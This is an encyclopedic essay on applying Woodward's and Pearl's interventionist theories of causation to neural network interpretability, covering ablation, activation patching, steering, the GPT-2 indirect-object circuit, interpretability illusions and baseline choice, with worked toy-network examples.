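# Interventionist theories of causal explanation applied to neural networks

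## Causal explanation by intervention, and how it is applied to a neural network

Interventionism is a theory of causation and explanation in the philosophy of science. It holds that a cause is something one could, at least in principle, manipulate to change its effect, and that explaining an outcome means saying how it would have differed if one of its causes had taken another value. James Woodward gave the theory its best-known form in *Making Things Happen* (2003), and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics used with it. Since about 2020, researchers studying the insides of artificial neural networks have reasoned in the same way, often citing Woodward, Pearl or both. They change a number inside a network while it runs and record what happens to the output.

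A neural network is a long calculation. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight set during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation, which later units take as input. A language model is a neural network that turns a stretch of text into a score for every possible next word. Someone who has the weights can inspect every step. If asked why the model continued a sentence with "Mary", they could print out every multiplication that led to the word.

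A printout of every operation a network performed would be accurate, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of the output. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant that we already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network. But they think these facts lack transparency, because they don't show a human reader the principles behind the network's behaviour. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, go further and consider a complete mathematical description, on its own, useless for explaining what a network does in a specific context. Part of the problem is that the printout doesn't separate the operations that affected the output from those that didn't. To separate them, we have to ask whether the output would have been different if a given part of the network had taken another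 value. Woodward's theory explains what this question means and how an experiment can answer it.

### Causes and interventions

In Woodward's account, causes and effects are variables, meaning properties or quantities that can take at least two values. According to *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Woodward co-wrote, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. Such an X is a difference-maker for Y.

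The definition depends on what counts as an intervention, because some deliberate changes can make a variable look like a cause when it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Air pressure determines both the reading and whether a storm comes, so the reading predicts the storm without causing it. Moving the needle at random would reveal this, but if an experimenter set the needle to match the air pressure, the reading would still predict the storm. The same entry describes a drug that has no effect on an illness. Patients recover when an experimenter gives it to them because the treatment has a placebo effect, so the experimenter's action causes the recovery, but not through the drug.

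Woodward excludes such cases by means of an intervention variable I, which works, as White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, explain, like a switch. I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y under four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. When I is on, X no longer depends on its other causes, and I alone settles its value.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
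4. I is independent of every other cause of Y that acts by a route not passing through X.

The placebo case breaks the condition that the intervention I affects Y only through X, and the experimenter who consults the air pressure breaks the independence condition. None of the conditions requires a human agent, so a natural process can qualify as an intervention if it has the right causal history.

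These conditions mention causes, so critics have called the theory circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the conditions cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but denies that the circularity is vicious, because checking them requires knowing how the intervention I is connected to X and to Y's other causes, not whether X causes Y. The objection has little force for neural networks, since anyone can see from the wiring which routes exist.

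Pearl defines an intervention without the variable I. He imagines setting X to a value while every other mechanism in the system stays as it was, and writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X has the value x. For example, a storm is likely when the barometer is observed to read low, but if someone sets the reading low, the probability of a storm is the same as it would ordinarily be.

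"Cause" also covers several relations that experiments can fail to distinguish. Suppose X acts on Y directly and also through Z, with Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ. Substituting gives Y = (a + bc)X, so if a = −bc, no intervention on X alone changes Y, and X is not a *total cause* of Y. X is still a *direct cause*, because some intervention on X changes Y while separate interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. It is also a *contributing cause* along the route through Z, because X affects Z and Z affects Y, even though the direct effect of X cancels the effect through Z. Whether a cause is direct depends on the chosen set of variables, because adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

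### Explanation as answers to what-if questions

Woodward also defines explanation in terms of interventions. To explain why Y has the value y, one needs a generalisation G relating changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true, and G must give y as the value of Y under an intervention that sets X to x. There must also be some other value x′ for which G correctly gives a different result, y′. This last requirement distinguishes the theory from its rivals. It means that an explanation must answer at least one what-if question, about how the outcome would differ if a variable took another value.

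Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that one explains a phenomenon by deducing it from general laws of nature and initial conditions. White and d'Avila Garcez repeat a well-known counterexample: every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy; John Jones regularly takes them; therefore John Jones avoids pregnancy. The deduction is valid, but the pills do not explain why Jones avoids pregnancy. On Woodward's account, this is because Jones would not have become pregnant even without them. His account also requires no laws, only a generalisation that keeps holding under some interventions, a property he calls invariance.

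The printout of multiplications is a deduction, since the weights and the input together entail the output. Unlike the deduction about the pills, which explains nothing, it meets Woodward's minimal conditions, because the network's equations are true and give the right answer to any what-if question someone computes. Critics of the theory, among them Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, have objected more generally that if answering more what-if questions makes an explanation better, the most detailed description should always be the best explanation. The objection has some force here, because the printout does not state which variables matter or how, and the minimal conditions do not require it to.

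White and d'Avila Garcez worry about the opposite failing, that many tools for explaining automated decisions give the customer only one counterfactual. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and he is told that it would have approved him at $35,000. This is true but tells him little about how the model uses income. $35,000 may be the exact threshold below which the model ignores income entirely, or $34,000 may have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. Jones cannot tell without an equation relating the model's inputs to its decision. The same criticism applies to research on the insides of networks, where a typical result is one intervention and one change in the output.

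### A network as a structural causal model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe how the theory applies to neural networks. A structural causal model consists of variables whose values come from outside the model, variables whose values the model determines, a function that computes each determined variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. In a network, the input comes from outside, the activations and output are the determined variables, and the functions are the network's own operations. An intervention do(Z = z′) replaces the function for Z with the constant z′, which removes every arrow into Z and leaves the rest of the causal graph unchanged. McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal system but do not claim that it has learned a causal model of the world.

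Few objects of science suit the interventionist theory as well as neural networks do. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a small network as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2) and points out that there is no randomness inside it, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention give exactly one result. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020), which helped bring this style of analysis to language models, notes that researchers can produce the model's output under any conceivable intervention on its units. Overwriting one activation takes a line of code, whereas any physical process that shifted the moon might well disturb the tides by some other route, and philosophers have had to argue about what it means to call a clean intervention on the moon possible.

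### Ablation, patching and steering

The simplest experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value such as zero or its average. If performance drops, the component was contributing to it.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. Millière and Buckner describe the procedure with a question about capitals. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on the same sentence with Germany in place of France, where the answer is "Berlin". In a further run on the Germany sentence, the researcher overwrites one component with its stored value from the France run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component carried information that made a difference to the answer. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) has a compact notation for this, M(x | A ← A(x′)): the output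 of model M on input x when node A takes the value it has on input x′. To score the result, Asiaee uses the fraction of the behaviour that the patch restores,

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

where g is some measure of the behaviour, the clean run supplies the stored activation and the corrupted run receives it. He cuts values below 0 or above 1 back to that range.

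Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to an activation, usually to push the output in a particular direction. Woodward's definition requires an intervention to cut a variable off from its other causes, which steering does not do, because the activation still varies with the input. Geiger and colleagues' framework includes steering because it allows soft interventions, which replace a variable's function with a different function, as well as hard ones, which replace it with a constant.

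These experiments supplement an older method, probing, in which a researcher trains a separate classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the property, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples, which carry the information even though the pond doesn't use it.

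A feature is an internal variable that researchers take to encode some property. It is often a direction in the space of activations rather than a single unit. A circuit is a set of connected components, formally a subgraph of the network's computation graph, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. The search for features and circuits is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) connects this research with the philosophical idea of mechanistic explanation, an account of how a phenomenon arises from the activities and organisation of parts. The paper counts support for intervention among the main virtues of such accounts.

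### The indirect-object task

Much of the argument about these methods concerns one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the other. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model on the task. The figures need not conflict, since a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word above both.

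GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that copies information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the output by path patching, a form of patching that changes only what one component sends along chosen routes. They replaced what each head sent directly to the output with what it would have sent on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell most for three heads in the later layers, which the researchers called name mover heads. These heads gave most of their attention to "Mary", and when tested on names in general, they copied the name more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the procedure one step further back and found heads that direct the name movers' attention away from "John". Another step back, they found heads that detect that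 "John" has occurred twice.

The 26 heads in the full circuit together find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its original value, retaining 87 per cent of it. They did not intervene on the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, so the result applies only to the heads.

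If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, and the share of cases in which the model scored the wrong name higher rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With a similar sentence about John, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone did not cause the rise. The test answers a what-if question about the input, and the circuit correctly predicted the direction of the change. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of the test without the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance for the statistical methods that Asiaee published in 2026.

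### A network with two hidden units

GPT-2 small is too large for anyone to check a causal claim about it by hand. The following network is small enough. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), two hidden units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
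| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Unit h1 counts the inputs that are on. Unit h2 is active only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count of 2 from h1.

Both hidden units are direct causes of y. The inputs are contributing causes, each acting through both hidden units. With x2 on, switching x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to y through h1 and subtracts 2 through h2, for a total effect of −1. Switching both inputs on together, from (0,0) to (1,1), adds 2 through h1 and subtracts 2 through h2, so the output stays the same even though both hidden units change.

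Correlation would be a poor guide to how this network works. If the four inputs are equally frequent, the correlation between h1 and y is zero, even though h1 feeds into y with a weight of 1. Observing that h1 equals 2 also differs from setting it to 2. The only input on which h1 equals 2 is (1,1), where y is 0. But setting h1 to 2 on the input (1,0), while leaving h2 at 0, changes y to 2.

Patching works as it does in a language model. With (1,0) as the clean input and (0,0) as the corrupted one, copying h1 from the clean run raises y from 0 to 1, a recovery of 1. If the corrupted input is (1,1) instead, copying h2 from the clean run gives y = 2. The formula then gives a recovery of 2, which the cut-off reduces to 1, so a patch that produces twice the clean output gets the same score as one that reproduces it.

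The plain ablation sets h1 to 0. On the input (1,0), the network originally has h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1, and the ablation changes y to 0 − 2·0 = 0. This change meets Woodward's conditions because it fixes h1 regardless of the inputs, the experimenter chose the value without regard to h2, and it can affect y only through h1, since the equation for h2 does not contain h1. So h1 is a difference-maker for y, and the experiment shows the answer to one what-if question, what y would have been on this input had h1 been 0.

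h1 does not detect the presence of exactly one active input, even though ablating it removed the network's signal that exactly one input was active. The table shows that h1 is highest when both inputs are on. The experiment also does not rule out a causal role for h2. On this input h2 is already 0, so ablating it to zero changes nothing, but setting it to 1 would lower y to −1. The size of the effect of ablating h1 also varies with the input. The ablation leaves y unchanged on (0,0) and lowers it from 0 to −2 on (1,1).

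A single ablation also can't establish the generalisation, because it tests only one point. The rule "on this input, y is 1 whenever h1 is above zero" fits the result as well as the true equation, y = h1 − 2·h2, does. Setting h1 to 2 would distinguish them, since the equation then gives y = 2 and the rule gives y = 1. By Woodward's definition, the equation together with the values h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 explains why y = 1 on the input (1,0).

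## Clean and unclean interventions on activations

An edit to an activation can mislead in two ways. It may be fat-handed, meaning that it changes causes of the output other than the intended one, so nobody can attribute the result to the intended variable. Or it may change exactly what it should but leave the network in an off-distribution state, an internal state that the network does not reach on inputs of the kind under study. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, lists both among the main risks of activation patching. Woodward's conditions rule out fat-handed interventions but not off-distribution states.

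### Editing a neuron and editing a feature

Overwriting a single neuron is surgical by construction, because it leaves every other equation in the network unchanged and can affect the output only through that neuron. Editing a feature may not be surgical, because features are usually directions across many neurons, and directions can overlap. Suppose two features lie along directions u and w, each of length 1, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. Later layers measure how much of each feature an activation a contains by taking the dot products u·a and w·a, called read-outs. Adding 1 along u raises the first read-out by 1, but it also raises the second by w·u = cos 60° = 0.5. If the output y depends only on the second feature, so that y = w·a, the edit raises y by 0.5. A researcher who thinks she has changed only the first feature will then wrongly conclude that the first feature causes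 y. As with the placebo, the intervention affected the outcome by a route that bypasses the intended variable.

The same edit is a clean intervention on the activation as a whole but a fat-handed one on the first feature. Whether an edit is clean therefore depends on which variable it is meant to change.

In this case, if u is (1, 0) and w is (0.5, 0.87), the researcher can repair the intervention by adding (1, −0.58), which raises the first read-out by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. But the researcher has to know about w to find this edit, and sometimes no such edit exists. If a third feature lies along w − u, which is (−0.5, 0.87), its read-out always equals the second minus the first, so nobody can change the first while holding both of the others fixed. Many researchers think language models store more features than they have dimensions. If they are right, the problem will be common.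 Philosophers have a related dispute about whether one can intervene at all on a variable that supervenes on others, and *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* appeals to fat-handed interventions to describe how a mechanism relates to its parts.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) recommends a check that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed. After editing the information about one property, the researcher runs probes for other properties. If their predictions are roughly unchanged, the edit passes what Harding calls the control condition. The edit along u would fail, because a probe for the second feature would register the extra 0.5. The check covers only the properties that someone thought to probe for. The paper responds to such worries by arguing that every science that relies on interventions has to deal with overlapping causes, and it cites the debate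 over magnetic stimulation of the brain. This seems right as a defence of the general method, but it doesn't show that any particular edit is clean.

### Hard and soft interventions

Hard interventions such as patching and ablation fix the target's value, while soft interventions such as steering do not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also classes scaling and further training as soft. Asiaee gives the example of replacing a group of units' computation with an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant).

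In the two-unit network introduced earlier, where y = h1 − 2·h2, adding 1 to h1 is a soft intervention. On the input (1,0), where h1 is 1, it has the same effect as the hard intervention that sets h1 to 2. Because the network is deterministic, any soft edit to a neuron has a hard equivalent on a single input. The two differ only across inputs. Adding 1 to h1 raises y by 1 on all four inputs, but h1 still varies with the input and so remains correlated with h2. A researcher can ignore that correlation when comparing each edited run with the unedited run on the same input, but not when comparing edited runs with each other. Soft interventions therefore do not strictly meet Woodward's definition, but this does little harm when the comparison is within an input. Being soft also does not make an edit fat-handed. Adding a constant to one neuron is surgical, while clamping a feature's read-out to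 a fixed value, which is a hard intervention, can disturb its neighbours just as steering does.

### States that no input produces

On the input (1,1), the two-unit network has h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0. Setting h2 to 0 puts the network in an off-distribution state, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, which gives y = 2. None of the four inputs produces that output, and y would never exceed 1 even if the inputs could be any numbers.

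The edit nevertheless meets all four of Woodward's conditions, for the same reasons as the ablation of h1 did. None of the conditions requires that the resulting state ever arise without intervention. Woodward's definition of a cause refers to "possible" interventions, but in *Making Things Happen* he counts an intervention as possible if a process meeting the conditions is logically or conceptually possible. Setting h2 to 0 clearly qualifies, since anyone with the code can do it. Changing the first of the three features in the plane while holding the other two fixed does not qualify, because the definitions of the three read-outs rule it out.

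A stricter reading, on which a possible intervention must leave the network in a state it could have reached unaided, would give the wrong answer here. The four inputs produce only three pairs of hidden values, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1). Each value of h1 comes with exactly one value of h2, so changing h2 alone always creates an unnatural pair, one that no input produces. On the stricter reading, h2 would therefore not be a direct cause of y, although it feeds into y with a weight of −2. The unnatural edit correctly shows that y is 0 on (1,1) because h2 cancels the count from h1.

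This works because y depends on h1 and h2 in the same way at every value. Larger networks contain thresholds, and an unnatural state can push a unit past a threshold that it never crosses on ordinary inputs. The experiment still correctly shows what the network would do in that state, but it may reveal little about how the network produces its ordinary behaviour.

### A dormant pathway

The best-known example comes from patching along a direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes directions that give the expected output when patched, even though the network does not use them in that way. The paper calls this an interpretability illusion.

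Their toy network has three hidden neurons and outputs its input unchanged. In a version with one sign altered, the input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first value plus 2 times the second plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. The third varies with the input and determines the output.

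On x = 1, the network has hidden values (1, 0, 1), and on x = 5 it has (5, 0, 5). We patch from the second run into the first, but only along the diagonal between the first two neurons, which is the direction (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1. The two runs differ along this diagonal because the first neuron differs. To make the values along the diagonal match, the patch adds 2 to both neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But the third neuron, which normally carries the signal, still has the value 1. The patch used variation in the disconnected neuron to switch on the dormant one. Patching either of these two neurons alone would not have changed the output.

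Makelov and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task to look for the effect in a real model. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the direction that encodes which of the two names came first. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. They searched in one feed-forward layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then repeated each patch without the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero.

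| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feed-forward layer loses most of its effect when the researchers remove a part that cannot affect anything by itself, and patching the whole layer has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. In another experiment, DAS found an even more effective direction after the researchers replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, so the method's success is very unlikely to have depended on anything the layer had learned.

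They found the same pattern when they made the larger GPT-2 XL replace one fact with another, such as the Eiffel Tower's location with the Colosseum's. They expect the illusion to be common wherever an unused feed-forward layer sits between two components that pass information around it. They advise searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and testing a direction by more than its effect on the output.

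### The reply from the inventors of the method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They include the developers of DAS, and Atticus Geiger is also an author of the paper they are replying to.

Their main argument is that good directions also fail the test of removing the part that the output weights ignore. In the toy network, the obviously good direction is the third neuron, (0, 0, 1). Removing its ignored component, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

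The calculation leaves the remaining direction at its shortened length. Makelov's code rescales it to length 1, which removes the loss, since the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but wrongly say it would make the loss even larger. However, the illusory diagonal also passes the rescaled test, and without rescaling it keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the good direction. This network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden values, so the remainder of any candidate points the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the bad direction here. Their objection is weaker against the GPT-2 experiment, where the layer's output has hundreds of dimensions and the whole-layer patch provides separate evidence.

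They also think the diagonal is not an illusion. If we describe the first two neurons by their values along the diagonal and at right angles to it, the network computes x − x + x. The diagonal contributes x, the direction at right angles contributes −x, and the third neuron contributes x. The diagonal is then a direct cause of the output, though the direction at right angles normally cancels its contribution. If we instead describe the network neuron by neuron, the diagonal is a combination of a disconnected unit and a dormant one. Much of the disagreement over the word "illusion" is about which variables to use, and interventions alone don't settle that.

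The two groups largely agree on the GPT-2 numbers but interpret them differently. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped about 70 per cent of predictions in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the feed-forward layer. They read the 4 per cent as a failed search. They give little weight to the fall in logit difference, because a model can lose about half its logit difference without changing its answer, as when the probability it gives the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a partial effect from one of them matters. Wu and colleagues also object that the facts experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which could produce a direction that merely returns the other answer. This is a serious flaw in the evidence that the effect is widespread,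 but it doesn't refute the warning about fitted directions.

### How far common methods shift activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) took up the general problem in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They begin with a proof about patching individual coordinates. Suppose that a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Coordinate patches always stay inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this requirement. The two-unit network does not meet it, because only three of the six combinations of h1's three values and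 h2's two values occur.

They then measured three methods on language models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features. The third is Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. They compared natural and edited activations by earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations.

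As the researchers themselves say, this does not show that the conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, credits them with showing that a non-trivial fraction of large patch effects are spurious, but they measured how far activations moved, not how many effects were spurious. The library labels an unusual activation "pernicious" if patching it has a large enough effect. It would therefore apply that label even when the patch correctly revealed a strong cause.

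### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues argue that some divergence is provably harmless. If a weight matrix W sends a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the change cannot affect anything after W. They extend this to the whole remaining computation, where a change is behaviourally null for a set of states if adding it to any state in the set leaves the output the same. Such a change may still alter intermediate steps, which would make it harmful to a claim about those steps.

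One constructed example of harmful divergence is a network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and is inactive on every natural input. Class A has the natural states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. But only the third unit is active, with the value 0.5, so the expected answer comes from a unit that plays no part in recognising natural members of A. Adding the same vector to the other B state also gives the answer A, but through the first unit, which natural members of A do activate.

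An edit can also have effects that stay dormant until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value and a class C. The edited state switches to C once the context value exceeds 0.75, instead of the usual 1, so a researcher who tested only low values would miss the problem.

The proof covers null changes, but Grant and colleagues concede that they have no method for classifying every other divergence as harmless or harmful. They think whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A hidden route is acceptable to someone who wants only to control a model, but not to someone who wants to know how it ordinarily works.

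To keep patched activations close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss of DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the values the patched state is supposed to have, and penalise the distance between the patched state and that average. With Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on this term alone instead of on behaviour cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy went from 0.997 to 0.9988. In further tests on classes that the alignment had not seen, greater divergence was associated with lower accuracy across 30 training runs (R² = 0.73). These settings are small and simple, and Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee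 that there are no hidden pathways.

### Whether distance is the right thing to measure

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well distance identifies the harmful cases. They planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions had depended on them.

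On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural activations was worse than chance at identifying interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. It scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5, because these interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. In a better test, Liu and Chen forced each neuron in later layers back into the range it has on natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This scored 0.82 or more when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

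When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the same task with planted out-of-range pathways present, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes ran mainly through those pathways. This supports Makelov and colleagues' claim that an optimiser will use a hidden route if one exists. The results seem to favour Wu and colleagues on how often such routes exist in unmodified models, where at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard interventions relied on neurons driven out of range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task after the researchers barred DAS from the most obvious directions. But the check detected at most 2.6 per cent of planted cases in which each neuron stayed in range, so the low figures cannot exclude hidden routes of that kind.

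### The price of staying natural

One response is to move activations only through states that normally occur in the network. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Feucht, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) fitted a curved surface to a model's natural activations and steered along it. The resulting changes in output resembled the model's ordinary behaviour, whereas steering in a straight line passed through unnatural regions and produced unnatural outputs.

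However, this can bring back fat-handedness when testing causes. In the two-unit network, the only natural way to raise h2 from 0 to 1 is to raise h1 to 2 as well. The output then falls from 1 to 0, but the result doesn't show which unit was responsible. Setting h2 to 1 while holding h1 at 1 lowers y to −1 and isolates h2's weight of −2, but it creates a state and an output that the network never produces naturally. When two variables always move together, a researcher has to break the correlation to tell their effects apart, so an unnatural intervention may be the only one that can reveal the causal structure. Grant and colleagues similarly argue that researchers can confirm a null direction does nothing by pushing activations along it.

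A researcher can still check whether an effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applied steering, patching and noise at one position in the text and then at the next. The activations drifted from their usual values by similar amounts at both positions and stayed within natural variation, but the effects on the model's stated confidence differed markedly. This is good evidence that the effects did not come from drift alone, but weaker evidence against a hidden pathway available only at the first position, since Liu and Chen found that such pathways can respond to edits that look entirely typical.

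## The choice of baseline in patching experiments

To patch or ablate an activation, a researcher replaces it with another value, called the baseline. The result can depend on the baseline as much as on the component under study. Philosophers have found that everyday causal claims also depend on what the cause is compared with, and some of them respond by including that alternative in the claim.

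### Causes and their alternatives

In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer borrows an example from Christopher Hitchcock. A railway switch has three settings: "local" sends the train slowly to the station, "express" sends it there quickly, and "broken" sends it to disaster. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was broken. If the alternative was express, they would have arrived anyway, and the setting only caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. Schaffer therefore thinks a complete causal claim has four parts: C rather than C* caused E rather than E*. Roughly, the claim is true if E* would have happened had C* happened.

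Some causal questions seem to have no definite answer until a contrast is specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) gives Hitchcock's case of Jane, who smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking causes cancer compared with not smoking, but prevents it compared with heavy smoking. In a related argument about explanation, Peter Lipton held that "why P rather than Q?" is a different question from "why P and not Q?", and that we answer the first much as in Mill's method of difference, by comparing two cases and looking for a cause that only one has. Patching between two matched prompts follows the same design.

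Philosophers disagree about whether the contrast belongs to causation or only to the question someone is asking. Schaffer holds that it is part of what a causal sentence means, so the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, reply that causation relates only a cause and an effect. On their view, C causes E if some relevant alteration of C would have made a significant difference to E, and which alterations are relevant doesn't vary with the conversation. Both sides cite Woodward in support, and his definitions are compatible with both views. He counts a variable as a difference-maker if *some* intervention on it changes the effect, without specifying a particular alternative, but every what-if question does specify one. Whichever view is right, a patching experiment always tests a contrastive claim,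 because it has to replace the original activation with a specific value.

### Four baselines for the same unit

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of a component z on some measure m of the output as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where x is the input, z₁ is the value z has on that input, and z₂ is the replacement. Nobody can calculate the effect without first choosing z₂.

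In the two-unit network, where y = h1 − 2·h2, the input (1,0) gives h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1. The table shows the output when we replace the value of one hidden unit and keep the other fixed.

| Baseline | h2 becomes | y | h1 becomes | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from (1,1) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean over the four inputs | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

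Replacing h2 in the same network lowers y by 2, by 0.5 or not at all, depending on the baseline. All four results follow from y = 1 − 2v, where v is the replacement value. The patch from (1,1) shows that y was 1 rather than −1 because h2 was 0 rather than 1. Replacing h2 with its mean shows that y was 1 rather than 0.5 because h2 was 0 rather than 0.25. The other two baselines replace 0 with 0, so they involve no contrast and can't show whether h2 matters.

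The baseline also affects which unit looks important. Replacing h1 with zero changes the output, but replacing h2 with zero doesn't. When replacing each unit with its mean, only h2 has an effect, because h1 already has its average value on this input. A researcher who discards every component with no effect would therefore keep only h1 under the zero baseline and only h2 under the mean baseline.

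Suppose we instead take h2's value from one of the four inputs at random. Three of the values leave y at 1 and the fourth lowers it to −1. The average output is 0.5, which none of the patches produces. Robert Northcott argues in *Causation and contrast classes* (2008) that a causal claim with several alternatives is well defined only if all of them, or none, stand in the right relation to the contrasting effect. By that standard, it is neither true nor false that h2's actual value, rather than some value from another input, caused y to be 1. A researcher can avoid the problem by reporting how often the output changes instead of the average change.

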